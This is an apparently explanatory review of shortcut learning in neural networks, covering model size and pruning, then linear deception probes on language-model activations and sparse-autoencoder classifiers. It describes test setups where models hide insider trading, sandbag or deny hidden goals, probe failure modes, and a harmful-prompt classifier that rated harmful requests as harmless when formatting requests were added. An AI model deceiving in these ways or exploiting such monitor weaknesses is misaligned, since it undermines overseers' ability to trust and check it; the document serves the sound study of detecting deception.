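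## Larger, pretrained and pruned networks

The Waterbirds experiment widened a representation without changing the network behind it. In practice, people usually get a wider representation by switching to a larger network, which also computes different features. Pham, Chan and colleagues (2021), in *The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization*, tested larger networks under ordinary training, without group weights. Increasing size did not raise worst-group error in any of their comparisons, and larger pretrained networks did better on two of four tasks.

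### Ordinary training with larger networks

Three of the tasks used images: Waterbirds, hair colour in CelebA with gender as the artefact, and lipstick in CelebA with earrings as the artefact. The fourth was MultiNLI, where a model decides whether a second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. The artefact is a negation word such as "nobody", which is far more common in contradictions. The rarest group, in which the second sentence contains a negation but still follows from the first, makes up 1,483 of the 205,357 training examples.

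Pham and colleagues varied depth in two families of image networks, ResNet (18 to 152 layers) and VGG, and width in ResNet18 and MobileNet. For MultiNLI, they varied both depth and width in BERT, a language model. They trained each network from either pretrained or random weights until it fitted nearly all the training data.

On Waterbirds, the pretrained ResNet152 had a worst-group error about 18 percent lower than the pretrained ResNet18. Larger pretrained BERT models also did better on MultiNLI. Size made no significant difference on the two CelebA tasks, or on any task when training started from random weights.

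This is compatible with Sagawa and colleagues' finding that greater width was harmful, because in their experiments width cancelled the benefit of group weights, which ordinary training doesn't use. When Pham and colleagues repeated the random-feature experiment on Waterbirds with ordinary training, worst-group error fell as they added features, then stayed around 50 percent beyond about 1,000 features.

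Pretraining probably explains why larger networks sometimes helped. A larger pretrained network may represent birds more clearly, whereas random features only recombine what a fixed network already computes. A large network that starts from random weights has to learn what a waterbird looks like from a few thousand pictures in which the background predicts the label nearly as well as the bird does. Pretraining on photographs of objects, including many birds, may also help less with classifying hair colour than with classifying birds.

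*Bias in Pruned Vision Models* (2023) notes that lipstick is hard to judge from the mouth alone in CelebA photographs, without indirect cues such as the person's gender. A larger network can't help much if the image barely shows the concept it is meant to learn.

Information about the groups helped more than size. Pham and colleagues compared their results from ordinary training with published results for group DRO, which needs group labels. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was 39 percent with ordinary training and 85 percent with group DRO. On MultiNLI, it was 68 percent and 78 percent, respectively.

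### Removing weights from image networks

*Pruning* makes a network smaller by setting some of its weights to zero, usually the ones closest to zero. It often leaves the width of the representation unchanged, so it can vary network size separately from width.

In *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?* (2019), Hooker, Courville and colleagues trained 30 networks at each of several pruning levels. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, removing 90 percent of the weights lowered average accuracy only from 76.7 to 72.6 percent. But in 637 of the classes, accuracy shifted by significantly more or less than the average.

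They also identified the images on which the most common answer of the pruned networks differed from that of the unpruned ones. At 90 percent pruning, these were about a tenth of the test images. They were hard even for an unpruned network, which classified only 40 percent of a sample correctly. When 85 people examined such images, they found a wrong or inadequate label on 20 percent, compared with 9 percent of other images. They also found several plausible objects in 59 percent, compared with 40 percent of other images. Part of what a network loses through pruning is therefore the ability to reproduce doubtful labels.

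Pruned networks were also more sensitive to corrupted images. Removing 90 percent of the weights lowered accuracy by 40 percent relative to the unpruned network under one kind of noise, and by 8 percent under changes in brightness. These tests don't measure shortcut learning, because the noise and brightness aren't correlated with any label.

How much corruptions harm a pruned network depends on the pruning method. *A Winning Hand* (Diffenderfer, Bartoldson and colleagues, 2021) compared six methods on CIFAR-10, a set of small images, and on a version with 15 kinds of corruption. Two standard methods made networks less robust, as in Hooker and colleagues' experiments. Two others, which repeatedly train the network, remove weights and return to an earlier stage of training, gave moderate gains in robustness. The largest gains came from methods that never train the weights and only search a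 random network for weights to remove. Like the ImageNet tests, these contain no artefact that suggests a wrong label, so the gains may not carry over to shortcuts.

*Characterising Bias in Compressed Models* (2020), also led by Sara Hooker, comes closer to a shortcut test because it uses hair colour in CelebA. Pruning 95 percent of a ResNet-18's weights raised the false positive rate for men by about 50 percent relative to the unpruned network. The increase appears related to the rarity of blond men in the training data. However, if "blond" is the positive class, a false positive is a non-blond man classified as blond. A network that relied more on gender would make the opposite mistake, classifying blond men as non-blond. The result therefore shows that pruning harms a poorly represented group, but it is weak evidence of a stronger shortcut. *Bias in Pruned Vision Models* found that both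 pruned and unpruned networks exaggerate correlations between attributes in CelebA.

### Smaller language models and word overlap

The clearest tests of how pruning affects shortcut learning use language models. *Robustness Challenges in Model Distillation and Pruning for Natural Language Understanding* (Du, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2021) shrank BERT-base in several ways, trained each version on MultiNLI, and tested it on HANS, a set of 30,000 artificial sentence pairs designed to defeat shortcuts such as word overlap. For example, "The lawyer thanked the judge" does not follow from "The judge thanked the lawyer", although both sentences use the same words. Random guessing on HANS gives 50 percent accuracy.

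| Model | Parameters | MultiNLI accuracy | HANS accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 109 million | 84.2% | 59.8% |
| 20% of weights removed | 87 million | 84.4% | 55.5% |
| 40% of weights removed | 65 million | 84.0% | 54.7% |
| 60% of weights removed | 44 million | 83.4% | 52.8% |
| 70% of weights removed | 33 million | 81.8% | 52.2% |
| DistilBERT | 66 million | 82.3% | 51.2% |
| MiniLM | 66 million | 83.1% | 51.4% |
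| First six layers of BERT-base | 66 million | 80.8% | 51.6% |
| Six-layer model pretrained separately | 66 million | 81.6% | 52.2% |

Removing a fifth of the weights left ordinary accuracy intact but lowered the HANS score by more than 4 points. DistilBERT and MiniLM were made by *distillation*, in which a small model is trained to imitate a larger one. They did about as badly on HANS as the two small models made without it, so distillation is probably not the main cause of their low scores. BERT-base with 40 percent of its weights removed has about as many parameters as these four models, but it keeps all 12 layers and did somewhat better. Depth may matter as well as the number of parameters.

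The effect was in the same direction but smaller on two other tasks, fact checking and recognizing duplicate questions. Removing 60 percent of the weights lowered scores on tests for shortcuts by 1 to 3 points, while ordinary accuracy changed by less than 1 point.

Du and colleagues also divided ordinary MultiNLI examples into easy ones, which a shortcut can solve, and hard ones. The accuracy gap between them was 16.1 points with 40 percent of the weights removed and 22.7 points with 85 percent removed. They conclude that pruned models overfit the shortcut examples. This comparison alone can't establish that, because almost any weakening of a model would lower accuracy more on hard examples than on easy ones. HANS is better evidence because the shortcut gives wrong answers there.

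Du and colleagues avoided much of this drop in accuracy without keeping more weights. They estimated each training example's difficulty from how much its loss varied across pruning levels, then trained the pruned model to imitate the full one, with less confident targets for the easy examples. With 40 percent of the weights removed, this method raised HANS accuracy from 54.7 to 58.6 percent, close to the full model's 59.8, without lowering accuracy on MultiNLI.

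### One layer or two

Experiments with very small networks suggest how extra capacity might help a model abandon a shortcut. In *When Data Imbalance Helps*, Chou and Hoang (2026) trained transformers, the type of network behind current language models, to say whether the sum of five whole numbers is odd or even. The shortcut was to check only whether the largest number is odd or even. They varied how often the shortcut gave the right answer in training, then tested on 2,048 examples where it was always wrong. A run counted as successful if the network got all of these examples right at any checkpoint. Every network was 64 numbers wide.

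| Network | Shortcut right in 50% of training examples | 70% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| One layer, one attention head | 33% of runs succeeded | 7% | 0% |
| One layer, two heads | 10% | 10% | 3% |
| Two layers, one head | 10% | 27% | 53% |
| Two layers, two heads | 0% | 43% | 77% |

At 90 percent agreement, networks of both depths quickly learned the shortcut. Almost all the one-layer networks kept it for all 15,000 passes through the data, but many two-layer networks later replaced it with the correct rule. The two-layer, two-head networks that succeeded ended with an average of 22 percent of their attention on the largest number, compared with 62 percent for those that failed.

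Chou and Hoang call the proposed mechanism *shortcut saturation*. Once the shortcut classifies most examples confidently, the losses on those examples approach zero, so they hardly change the network. Examples that conflict with the shortcut still have large losses and dominate further training. A second layer may give the network enough capacity to learn the correct rule before it stops using the shortcut.

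At 90 percent agreement, the conflicting examples pulled on the network's weights 8.8 times as strongly, on average, as the other examples in one-layer, one-head networks, and 16.8 times as strongly in two-layer, two-head networks. The first figure is roughly what a stuck network would produce. Such a network stops changing when the opposing pulls cancel, so if 90 percent of the examples pull one way with average strength *s* and 10 percent pull the other way with average strength *c*, then 0.9*s* = 0.1*c*, and *c* is nine times *s*. A strong pull from the conflicting examples is therefore not enough to remove the shortcut.

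These results may not generalize. On one of the four tasks, which used remainders after division by three, a one-layer network succeeded in 50 percent of runs, more than any two-layer network. Chou and Hoang say the depth threshold is their finding least likely to apply in other settings. Success was also often temporary. With a stronger penalty on large weights, 21 of 30 two-layer, two-head runs succeeded, but 15 of them later returned to the shortcut. Hermann and colleagues, using different artificial data, found that deeper networks relied too heavily on the more available feature.

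The task is also unusual because knowing four of the five numbers doesn't help predict whether the sum is odd, so a network gets little reward for partial progress. This may be why two-layer networks did so badly when the shortcut was uninformative. A shortcut that is usually right gives training a starting point. This is less likely to be necessary for a concept like a reviewer's opinion, which single words already help predict.

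### Large learning rates

The same kind of imbalance between examples may explain why some networks are both robust to shortcuts and easy to prune. In *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility*, Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues (2025) varied the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights. They trained image networks ranging from small ones to a Wide ResNet-101, on datasets that included the stars and moons described by Geirhos and colleagues. Higher rates, up to the point where training broke down, generally improved accuracy on test data where the artefact no longer predicted the label. Networks trained at higher rates also kept more of that accuracy after pruning. A pretrained transformer showed the same pattern on CelebA, measured by worst-group accuracy.

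Their explanation is that large steps make a network's scores grow quickly while it still follows the shortcut. Suppose a two-class network gives every example a score of size *k* in favour of the class the artefact suggests. The loss is ln(1 + e^(−*k*)) when that class is correct and ln(1 + e^*k*) when it is wrong. If 2.5 percent of the examples conflict with the artefact, they account for about 10 percent of the total loss at *k* = 1 and about 95 percent at *k* = 5. Confident mistakes thus give conflicting examples extra weight, without anyone labelling the artefact. With small steps, the network can more easily keep the shortcut and memorize the exceptions.

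In the previous section, growing scores made group weights useless after the classifier had fitted every example. Here, the scores grow while the classifier still misclassifies the conflicting examples. In several datasets, test accuracy closely tracked the highest share of the loss that came from conflicting examples at any point in training.

Robustness and prunability can therefore have a common cause, so when a heavily pruned network is robust, its small size may not be the reason. The learning rate could also account for part of an apparent size effect if the best rate depends on size. Du and colleagues used one rate for every model, and Pham and colleagues used the same settings for all sizes within a series.

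### Current language and vision-language models

More recent tests show no reliable benefit from scale. *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (2026) examines models such as CLIP, which learn from images paired with text. When only model size varied, larger models were on average 2.6 percent more accurate on ImageNet but 4.2 percent less accurate on the worst group in UrbanCars, a set of car images in which both the background and a nearby object are artefacts. Across a wider range of models, size correlated at 0.68 with overall performance but at only 0.05 with performance on datasets with several artefacts. The size and curation of the training data predicted robustness more reliably than model size did.

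Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, tested models that answer multiple-choice questions about images. They collected 124 photographs in which something misleading suggests a wrong answer, such as ski poles held by someone who is walking, and generated ten similar images for each. Guessing would be right 40.7 percent of the time. GPT-4o mini is presumably the smaller of the two GPT models, although OpenAI has not published their sizes.

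| Model | Misleading photographs | Generated images | Ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 11B | 37.9% | 42.6% | 73.1% |
| Llama 3.2, 90B | 31.5% | 38.1% | 78.2% |
| Qwen2.5-VL, 7B | 33.9% | 42.8% | 79.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL, 32B | 37.9% | 42.4% | 77.6% |
| GPT-4o mini | 21.8% | 23.4% | 73.6% |
| GPT-4o | 15.3% | 47.0% | 82.7% |

The larger Llama model did worse on the misleading images, although it did better on ordinary questions. But the first column covers only 124 photographs, and the Llama models differ there by eight questions and the Qwen models by five. GPT-4o scored low on these photographs because Yang and colleagues chose them from questions it had got wrong. On the generated images, it did twice as well as GPT-4o mini.

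In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OLMo 2 language models of three sizes on facts from Wikipedia. Each type of fact, such as a person's birthplace or a book's genre, had its own sentence pattern. When a fact appeared in the pattern of another type, accuracy fell from 93 to 42 percent in the 1-billion-parameter model, from 92 to 51 percent in the 7-billion one and from 94 to 40 percent in the 13-billion one. The larger models coped better with paraphrases of the usual pattern, with accuracy rising from 53 percent in the smallest model to 84 percent in the largest, but they were no less dependent on the pattern.

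The same problem occurs in the data that developers use to turn a language model into an assistant. In *Chunky Post-Training*, Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) studied Tülu 3, whose versions with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters share the same fine-tuning examples. They measured three accidental habits, including very short answers to questions in Malay or Indonesian. All three models learned these habits. The smallest did so most consistently, but there was no clear trend with size. Such habits also appear in much more capable models. Claude Haiku 4.5, released in late 2025, answered "Is 5+8=13?" by calling the sum incorrect and then giving 13 as the correct answer.

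Changing the training data had clearer effects than changing the size. Tülu 3 had learned to reject true statements about inventors because its data contained about 250 questions with a false premise, such as that James Watt invented the airplane. Murray and colleagues reduced these errors by removing such questions or adding similar ones with a true premise. Yang and colleagues fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on generated images of some artefacts and tested it on photographs with other artefacts. Its accuracy on the photographs rose from 35 to 78 percent, far more than any difference between model sizes in their tests, but its accuracy on ordinary questions fell by 14 percent.

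## Deception probes restricted to a few directions

Limiting the directions a probe can use could make it more reliable, even if the network stays the same. This is because a language model's activations encode many more features than anyone would think to check, including combinations of simpler features. Such a combination can mislead a probe even if no simple artefact varies with the label.

### Features that agree until the data change

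The *exclusive or* of two features, written *a* XOR *b*, is true when exactly one of them is true. Suppose *a* means that a response is deceptive, *b* means that it is about money, and none of the training responses are about money. Then *a* and *a* XOR *b* have the same value on every training response. If the activations encode both, the training data can't show which one the probe should use. On responses about money, the two always have opposite values.

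The full stop in the film reviews varied with the label, so someone might have noticed it. Here, *b* never varies during training, so it has no correlation with the label. To rule out such problems, the training data would have to vary in every feature the model encodes.

How much harm the XOR does depends on how strongly the activations encode it. Suppose they encode *a* as +*s* or −*s* along one direction, and *a* XOR *b* as +*t* or −*t* along a perpendicular one. Among probes that score deceptive training responses +1 and honest ones −1, the one with the smallest weights gives these directions weights of *s*/(*s*² + *t*²) and *t*/(*s*² + *t*²). When *b* becomes true, the second number changes sign, and a deceptive response scores

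(*s*² − *t*²) / (*s*² + *t*²).

If both features are equally strong, the score is zero and the probe does no better than chance. If *a* is twice as strong, the score is 0.6, so the probe still classifies every response correctly, but with less confidence.

Language models seem to encode such combinations. Linear probes on the activations of Llama-2-13B can recover almost perfectly whether a statement has exactly one of two unrelated features, beginning with "Alice:" and containing the word "not". They can no longer do this after the model's weights are shuffled, so the combination appears to be a product of training. Yet a probe trained to recognize true statements on examples beginning with "Alice:" also works on statements beginning with "Bob:".

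The most likely reason is that the activations encode simple features more strongly than their XORs. The simple features are more useful for predicting text, and an XOR may be only a by-product. For example, if the model computes *a* slightly differently when *b* is present, that difference can be enough for a probe to recover the XOR.

A toy model in *Compressed Computation* (Newgas, 2025) suggests another reason. The model learned to compute whether both inputs were on, for every pair of its 100 inputs. For any one pair, its neurons fell into four types. Other weighted sums of the same neurons give other combinations of the two inputs, including their XOR. With Newgas's example responses and equal numbers of each neuron type, the sum of squared weights needed to recover the XOR is about four times that needed to recover one input. A penalty on large weights therefore favours the single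 input over the XOR.

High probe accuracy is weak evidence about how a model encodes a property. Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, points out that a linear probe can be accurate even on random features if the set of features is rich enough. The property may dominate the representation or be a small part of a much larger curved structure. In the second case, the rest of that structure can affect how the probe performs on new data.

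### Choosing among principal components

In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) found that keeping only the strongest directions did not help on their harder tests, but a different choice of directions did. The strongest directions might seem the safer choice if XORs are weakly encoded.

They trained probes on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using responses in which the model played a character with a reason to lie. GPT-4o labelled the responses, and removing the ambiguous ones left 172 deceptive and 59 honest examples. Each example was a list of 4,096 numbers from one layer, averaged over the words of the response. With so many more numbers than examples, a linear probe could fit almost any labels.

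The probes were then tested on three other kinds of deception. In the first test set, the model acts as a trader and reports on a trade, either admitting or hiding that it used inside information. In the second, the model has already hidden its use of inside information, and someone asks it to confirm that it used none. In the third, the model deliberately does badly on some tasks because its instructions tell it to, which is known as *sandbagging*.

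To limit the directions a probe could use, Yoo and Skapars computed the principal components of the role-play activations, numbered from highest variance to lowest. Each example is then represented by its positions along these components, and an experimenter can keep any subset of them. This calculation doesn't use the labels, so a component can have high variance because of topic, tone or anything else that differs between responses.

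Yoo and Skapars kept the first 100 components, then searched for a useful subset. Starting with none, the search added whichever component most improved the AUROC on the test set, and stopped when no addition raised it by more than 0.001. The probe's weights always came from the role-play data, but the search used labels from the test set. They ran the search on four fifths of each test set and measured the result on the remaining fifth, rotating through all five parts.

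| Training labels | Directions available to the probe | AUROC, insider-trading reports | AUROC, sandbagging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role-play | All 4,096 | 0.706 | 0.606 |
| Role-play | 14 or 15 components, on average, chosen with test-set labels | 0.929 | 0.832 |
| Role-play | 19 components, chosen from descriptions | 0.881 | 0.662 |
| Same kind of data as the test set | First 100 components | 0.936 | 0.869 |

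The full-width probe scored 0.874 on the confirmation test, which left less room for improvement. The search selected eight components on average on this test.

The last row shows that the first 100 components contain enough information to detect deception in both test sets. The full-width probe did poorly because it learned the wrong direction from the role-play data.

Using fewer directions was not enough to correct this. When Yoo and Skapars trained a probe on the highest-variance components, it did far worse on insider-trading reports and sandbagging than a probe using the same number of components chosen by search. Both probes had the same number of adjustable weights and could fit equally many labellings of the training data, so the difference came from which directions they used.

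The search mostly picked components with low variance. Of the 13 it chose using all the labelled insider-trading reports, only two were among the 13 with the highest variance. But of the 15 components with the most influence on a probe trained on role-play, ten were among the 12 with the highest variance. A probe restricted to those 15 components had about the same AUROC on the test sets as one using the full representation.

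Choosing the components that best separated honest from deceptive responses in the test set was also unreliable. It worked well for insider-trading reports, but for sandbagging the AUROC fell below 0.5. A component can separate the classes in both datasets, yet have higher values for deceptive responses in one and for honest responses in the other. The weight learned from role-play then has the wrong sign for the test set.

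### How much the search shows

The possibility of opposite signs also weakens the evidence that the search found a general representation of deception. Even if the signs learned from role-play had nothing to do with deception elsewhere, about half the components that separate the test classes would have the right sign by luck, and a search with access to the test labels could find them. Holding back some test examples doesn't rule this out, because a sign that is right by luck is right throughout the test set.

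The three tests had few selected components in common. Yoo and Skapars list 13 for insider-trading reports, 7 for the confirmation test and 15 for sandbagging. No component appears in all three lists, and five appear in two. Random lists of these lengths drawn from 100 components would have about four such overlaps on average. One of the five mainly separates language about illness and leave from language about project status, a distinction with no obvious connection to sandbagging. Repeating the search after shuffling the role-play labels would show how much of the improvement comes from lucky signs.

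Selecting components without test labels better shows whether the approach could work in practice. For each of the 100 components, GPT-5-mini received the eight role-play examples with the highest values and the eight with the lowest. It described how the two groups differed and rated from 1 to 10 how useful the component would be for detecting deception elsewhere. The highest rating was 6, which 19 components received in both of two runs. One of these separated denials and deflections from answers that gave details.

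A probe restricted to these 19 components closed 78 percent of the gap between the full-width and searched probes on insider-trading reports, but only 25 percent on sandbagging. It did much better on both than a probe restricted to the 19 highest-variance components. The language model's ratings added knowledge about deception that the role-play labels did not contain.

These results all come from one layer of one model and one small training set, which has known problems. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, tested existing deception probes on honest tasks that involve deceptive-looking text, such as an actor reciting a student's false excuse or a writing assistant paraphrasing a lie. Probes trained on the same role-play dataset often flagged these responses as deceptive.

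### Changing the training examples

Better training data can improve a probe without restricting its directions. For *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained 2,000 probes on Gemma 2 9B. Their examples paired simple facts with an instruction to be honest or deceptive, and each probe learned to tell which kind of instruction the model had received. The wording of the instructions explained 70.6 percent of the variation in AUROC, compared with 2.7 percent for the choice of layer, 2.5 percent for the set of facts, and 0.6 percent for the choice of words from which they took activations.

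No single wording of the instructions worked well for every kind of deception. Averaged over ten test sets, the standard instructions gave an AUROC of 0.689, and the best single alternative gave 0.721. Choosing the best of 23 wordings separately for each test set raised the average to 0.797, but this selection used test labels, as the component search did, so the higher average is partly due to luck.

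Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, trained probes on Gemma 3 models with 1 to 27 billion parameters, using answers the models gave when told either to be honest or to lie. The probes' AUROC was at least 0.998 on new answers of the same kind, but it fell when the models had to answer in one of eight styles, such as a pirate's or a child's. The average AUROC over the styles was 0.652 for the 1B model, 0.759 for the 4B, 0.609 for the 12B and 0.485 for the 27B.

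Limiting the probes to a few directions would probably not have prevented this, because a few directions were enough to learn most of what distinguished the two sets of training answers. Probes using only the ten components with the highest variance still had an AUROC of at least 0.977 on the original kind of answer. With five components it was at least 0.908, and with one it was between 0.609 and 0.804.

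Kumar then added answers in four of the styles to the training data and tested the probes on the other four. The average AUROC was 0.979 for the 4-billion-parameter model and 0.983 for the 27-billion one. Kumar concludes that the weaker results for larger models were entirely due to narrow training data. But the figures don't support this, because most of the recovery occurred without the additional styles:

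| Model | Original experiment, standard data | Later experiment, standard data | Later experiment, added styles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 4B | 0.778 | 0.916 | 0.979 |
| Gemma 3, 27B | 0.485 | 0.921 | 0.983 |

All figures are averages over the four styles left out of training. For the 27-billion-parameter model, the later experiment used layer 34 instead of layer 27, which probably accounts for most of the improvement. The added styles helped, but much less than the rise from 0.485 to 0.983 suggests. The original decline with model size may also have been largely due to the choice of layer, since the two models did about equally well in the later experiment.

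Varying the style of the training data, for example with pirates and robots, also leaves another artefact in place, the link between the instruction to lie and the "deceptive" label. In 29 to 41 percent of the examples with that label, the model may have answered correctly despite the instruction. The probes identified these examples as reliably as actual lies, so they were detecting something about the instruction.

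### True answers that break the rules

*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) tests directly for this kind of artefact. It compares eight linear probes from earlier research, an adapted version of one of them, and a new probe. The probes differ mainly in their training data.

The first test used 15 personas with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. In the ordinary version, true answers came from the default assistant and false ones from a persona, so a probe could succeed by recognizing the system prompt, the text that sets the model's role. In the shared-prompt version, both kinds of answer came after the persona's system prompt.

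Three further tests contained examples where truth conflicted with something that often accompanies it: how likely the model is to give the answer, what the current persona believes, or whether the answer follows instructions. For example, one task asked for the sum of 7 and 6 in square brackets. The true answer, "(13)", broke the formatting rule, while the false answer, "[11]", followed it.

The table gives the AUROC for ranking true answers above false ones on Llama 3.3 70B. It covers five of the existing or adapted probes, with the new probe in the last row.

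| Training data | Personas, ordinary | Personas, shared prompt | Likelihood | Persona's belief | Following instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True and false statements in a chat | 0.899 | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
| Role-played deception | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.720 | 0.640 | 0.393 |
| Facts after instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.399 | 0.747 | 0.170 |
| Instructed honest and false answers, then "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
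| Answers that repeat or contradict the system prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.639 | 1.000 | 0.032 |
| True and false statements, plus questions with an instruction to answer falsely | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

Most of the earlier probes appeared to work in the ordinary persona test, but several failed once the system prompt no longer revealed the label. In the last column, an AUROC near zero means the probe almost always ranked the obedient false answer above the disobedient true one. The fifth row comes from 129,776 responses, so a large dataset did not prevent the problem.

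The new probe's training data closely resemble those in the first row. The main addition is a set of questions where the system prompt tells the model to give the wrong answer. The training data include both the right and wrong answers to these questions, labelled by whether they are true. A probe that detects obedience misclassifies these examples, so they serve as conflicting examples.

Perfect scores on likelihood and obedience are unsurprising, since the new training examples were designed to separate both from truth. The improvement on personas is stronger evidence, because no personas appeared in the training data. But other artefacts probably remain. On Gemma 4 31B, the "Did you lie?" probe scored almost perfectly on all three conflict tests, but its AUROC was only 0.171 on the shared-prompt persona test.

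### A large and varied training set

Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) took the data approach much further in *Telling FIBS*. FIBS contains 163,016 conversations from 28 sources, each labelled by whether the final response includes a statement that the model should know is false. The researchers balanced the labels and controlled for text length and the number of messages.

About three quarters of the examples add a follow-up question to an existing conversation. After an honest or deceptive answer, the user might ask, "Did you answer accurately?", and the model replies "Yes" or "No". The reply is false if the first answer was deceptive and the reply is "Yes", or if the first answer was honest and the reply is "No". The label is therefore an XOR of whether the first answer was deceptive and whether the reply is "No". If all four combinations are equally common, neither of these predicts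 the label alone. The probe is meant to learn this XOR, unlike the one in the earlier example, which could mislead it.

The main tests used agents, models that carry out tasks with software tools. Some agents had a hidden side task, and the probe had to identify the steps that served it. Before reading the activations, the experimenters inserted a question asking whether the agent had done anything the user had not requested. They compared the probe's scores after the replies "Yes" and "No", which removes any part of the score that depends only on the rest of the conversation.

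In three large models, AUROC kept rising as the training set grew from about 3,000 examples to 152,980. Every training set drew equally on all 28 sources, so the improvement came from the number of examples rather than a greater variety of sources.

Giving probes access to more of the activations did not generally make them worse. The simplest type applied a separate linear probe to the final word of the response at each of six layers and averaged the scores. The most flexible was a small transformer that used the whole final exchange at all six layers. On most of the larger agents, the AUROCs of the four types of probe were within 0.05 of each other. On Kimi K3, the two types that used the whole exchange reached 0.98, compared with 0.89 for the linear ones. At least in these tests, a probe with enough varied data could use many more activation values without relying more on artefacts.

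One comparison also rules out wording as an explanation. Two specially trained models denied having the same hidden goal, in transcripts with the same structure, but only one of them was lying. A FIBS-trained probe distinguished the two sets of activations with an AUROC of 0.995. But across eight models with hidden goals, the median AUROC for this type of probe was 0.908, against 0.913 for comparing how likely the model was to answer "Yes" or "No" when asked about its honesty.

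Most of the conversations in FIBS are artificial, and few contain the reasoning that current models write before answering. The probes performed much worse on the smallest model in each family. Hollinsworth and colleagues also warn that false alarms may be a problem in real use.

### Only a handful of deceptive examples

Developers may have thousands of honest responses but only a few confirmed lies. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, tested whether many negative examples (honest responses) can make up for having few positive ones (lies). They trained several kinds of probe on 1 to 10 positive examples and either equally few negatives or many more.

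The additional negatives raised the AUROC of the five best kinds of probe by an average of 0.045 when detecting spam emails and 0.055 when detecting dishonest answers. The gains almost disappeared with 50 to 150 positives.

A simple calculation shows why the benefit is limited. Suppose a probe follows the difference between the average activations of the two classes, and both classes have variance σ² along some direction. With *p* positive and *q* negative examples, the variance of the estimated difference is

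σ² × (1/*p* + 1/*q*).

With five positives and five negatives, this is 0.4σ². Using 1,750 negatives reduces it to 0.2σ², but adding more can't reduce it further. Extra negatives also can't remove an artefact shared by all five positives unless some of the negatives have it too.

The gains did not clearly carry over from email to text-message spam. When Tyagi and Heimersheim tested the email probes on text messages, the extra negatives raised AUROC by only 0.012. At a threshold that flagged 1 percent of legitimate messages, the share of spam caught fell by 3.1 percentage points. With 50 to 150 positives, both measures fell.

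Generating more positives with a language model also had limited value. Doubling the number of spam examples with GPT-4o mini raised AUROC by 0.026, about as much as doubling the number of real ones. Generating 10 or 20 times as many made the probes worse on average, especially when there were very few real examples. Some of the generated emails were very similar, and the probes may have learned the language model's style.

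Tyagi and Heimersheim found that probes on larger Qwen3 models, which also have wider activations, generally needed fewer positive examples. The trend was less regular on text messages, where probes on the 1.7-billion-parameter model sometimes did better than those on the 4-billion-parameter model.

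## Sparse features against full activations on 113 tasks

A single principal component can mix several concepts. A *sparse autoencoder* is instead trained to find directions that each stand for one concept. It is a small network that rewrites an activation as a weighted sum of a few entries from a large dictionary of directions. It learns this dictionary from a language model's activations, without labels. Researchers call each entry a feature and can often describe it in a few words, such as "mentions of living rooms".

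Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, give a common form of the training objective. For an activation *h*, an encoder computes a list *z* with one number per feature, and a decoder tries to rebuild the activation as *b* + *Dz*, where the columns of *D* are the directions. Training minimizes the average of

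|*h* − *b* − *Dz*|² + λ × Ω(*z*).

The first term penalizes inaccurate reconstruction. The second penalizes active features, for instance through the sum of their absolute values. Some designs instead keep only a fixed number of the largest values in *z*.

An activation of the language model Gemma-2-9B has 3,584 numbers. One public autoencoder for this model has about 131,000 features, of which roughly 114 are active on an average token. The autoencoder's representation is therefore about 37 times as wide as the activation, though it contains no extra information. A probe uses only a few of the features, perhaps 16 or 128.

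### Why sparse features looked promising

By Cover's theorem, a linear probe on 16 features can fit arbitrary labels for at most 17 examples, while a probe on all 3,584 numbers can do so for 3,585, so the sparse probe should overfit less. Researchers at Google DeepMind also expected it to avoid artefacts, because a probe on the full activation can add up many subtle cues, whereas a sparse one might be limited to the most important concepts (Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2025, *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks*).

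This argument is weaker for an artefact that predicts the labels well. If the dictionary has a feature for final full stops, and the favourable film reviews all end in one, a method that uses the labels to select features will select the full-stop feature too.

Selecting features also brings back some of the risk of chance correlations. With 200 examples, the earlier formula puts the largest chance correlation at 0.34 for 131,000 independent numbers and 0.29 for 4,096. The real risk is smaller because many features are never active in a given dataset, but choosing 16 features from 131,000 is still riskier than starting with only 16.

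Early evidence slightly favoured sparse features. *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers* (Bricken, Marcus and colleagues, 2024) reported preliminary experiments at Anthropic on detecting prompts related to bioweapons. On artificial prompts, classifiers using sparse features did about as well as those using raw activations, or slightly better, when both used the highest value each feature or activation reached anywhere in the prompt. On prompts written by people, raw activations were slightly better. Sparse features had their largest advantage on prompts translated into other languages or encoded in formats such as base64, with an AUROC of 0.96 against 0.90 for raw activations.

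Both kinds of classifier had also learned an artefact of the artificial data, in which requests for academic formatting, such as a word count and italic headers, were associated with harmless prompts. Bricken and colleagues noticed this because one feature responded to such requests. They added each of three formatting requests separately to 300 harmful prompts, and both classifiers rated almost all of the 900 resulting prompts as harmless.

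### Five rival methods and a rule for comparing them

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested sparse probes much more widely, on 113 yes-or-no tasks. These included predicting whether a headline appeared on a front page, whether an athlete plays basketball, and whether one sentence follows from another. Their main experiments used Gemma-2-9B activations from the last token of each text.

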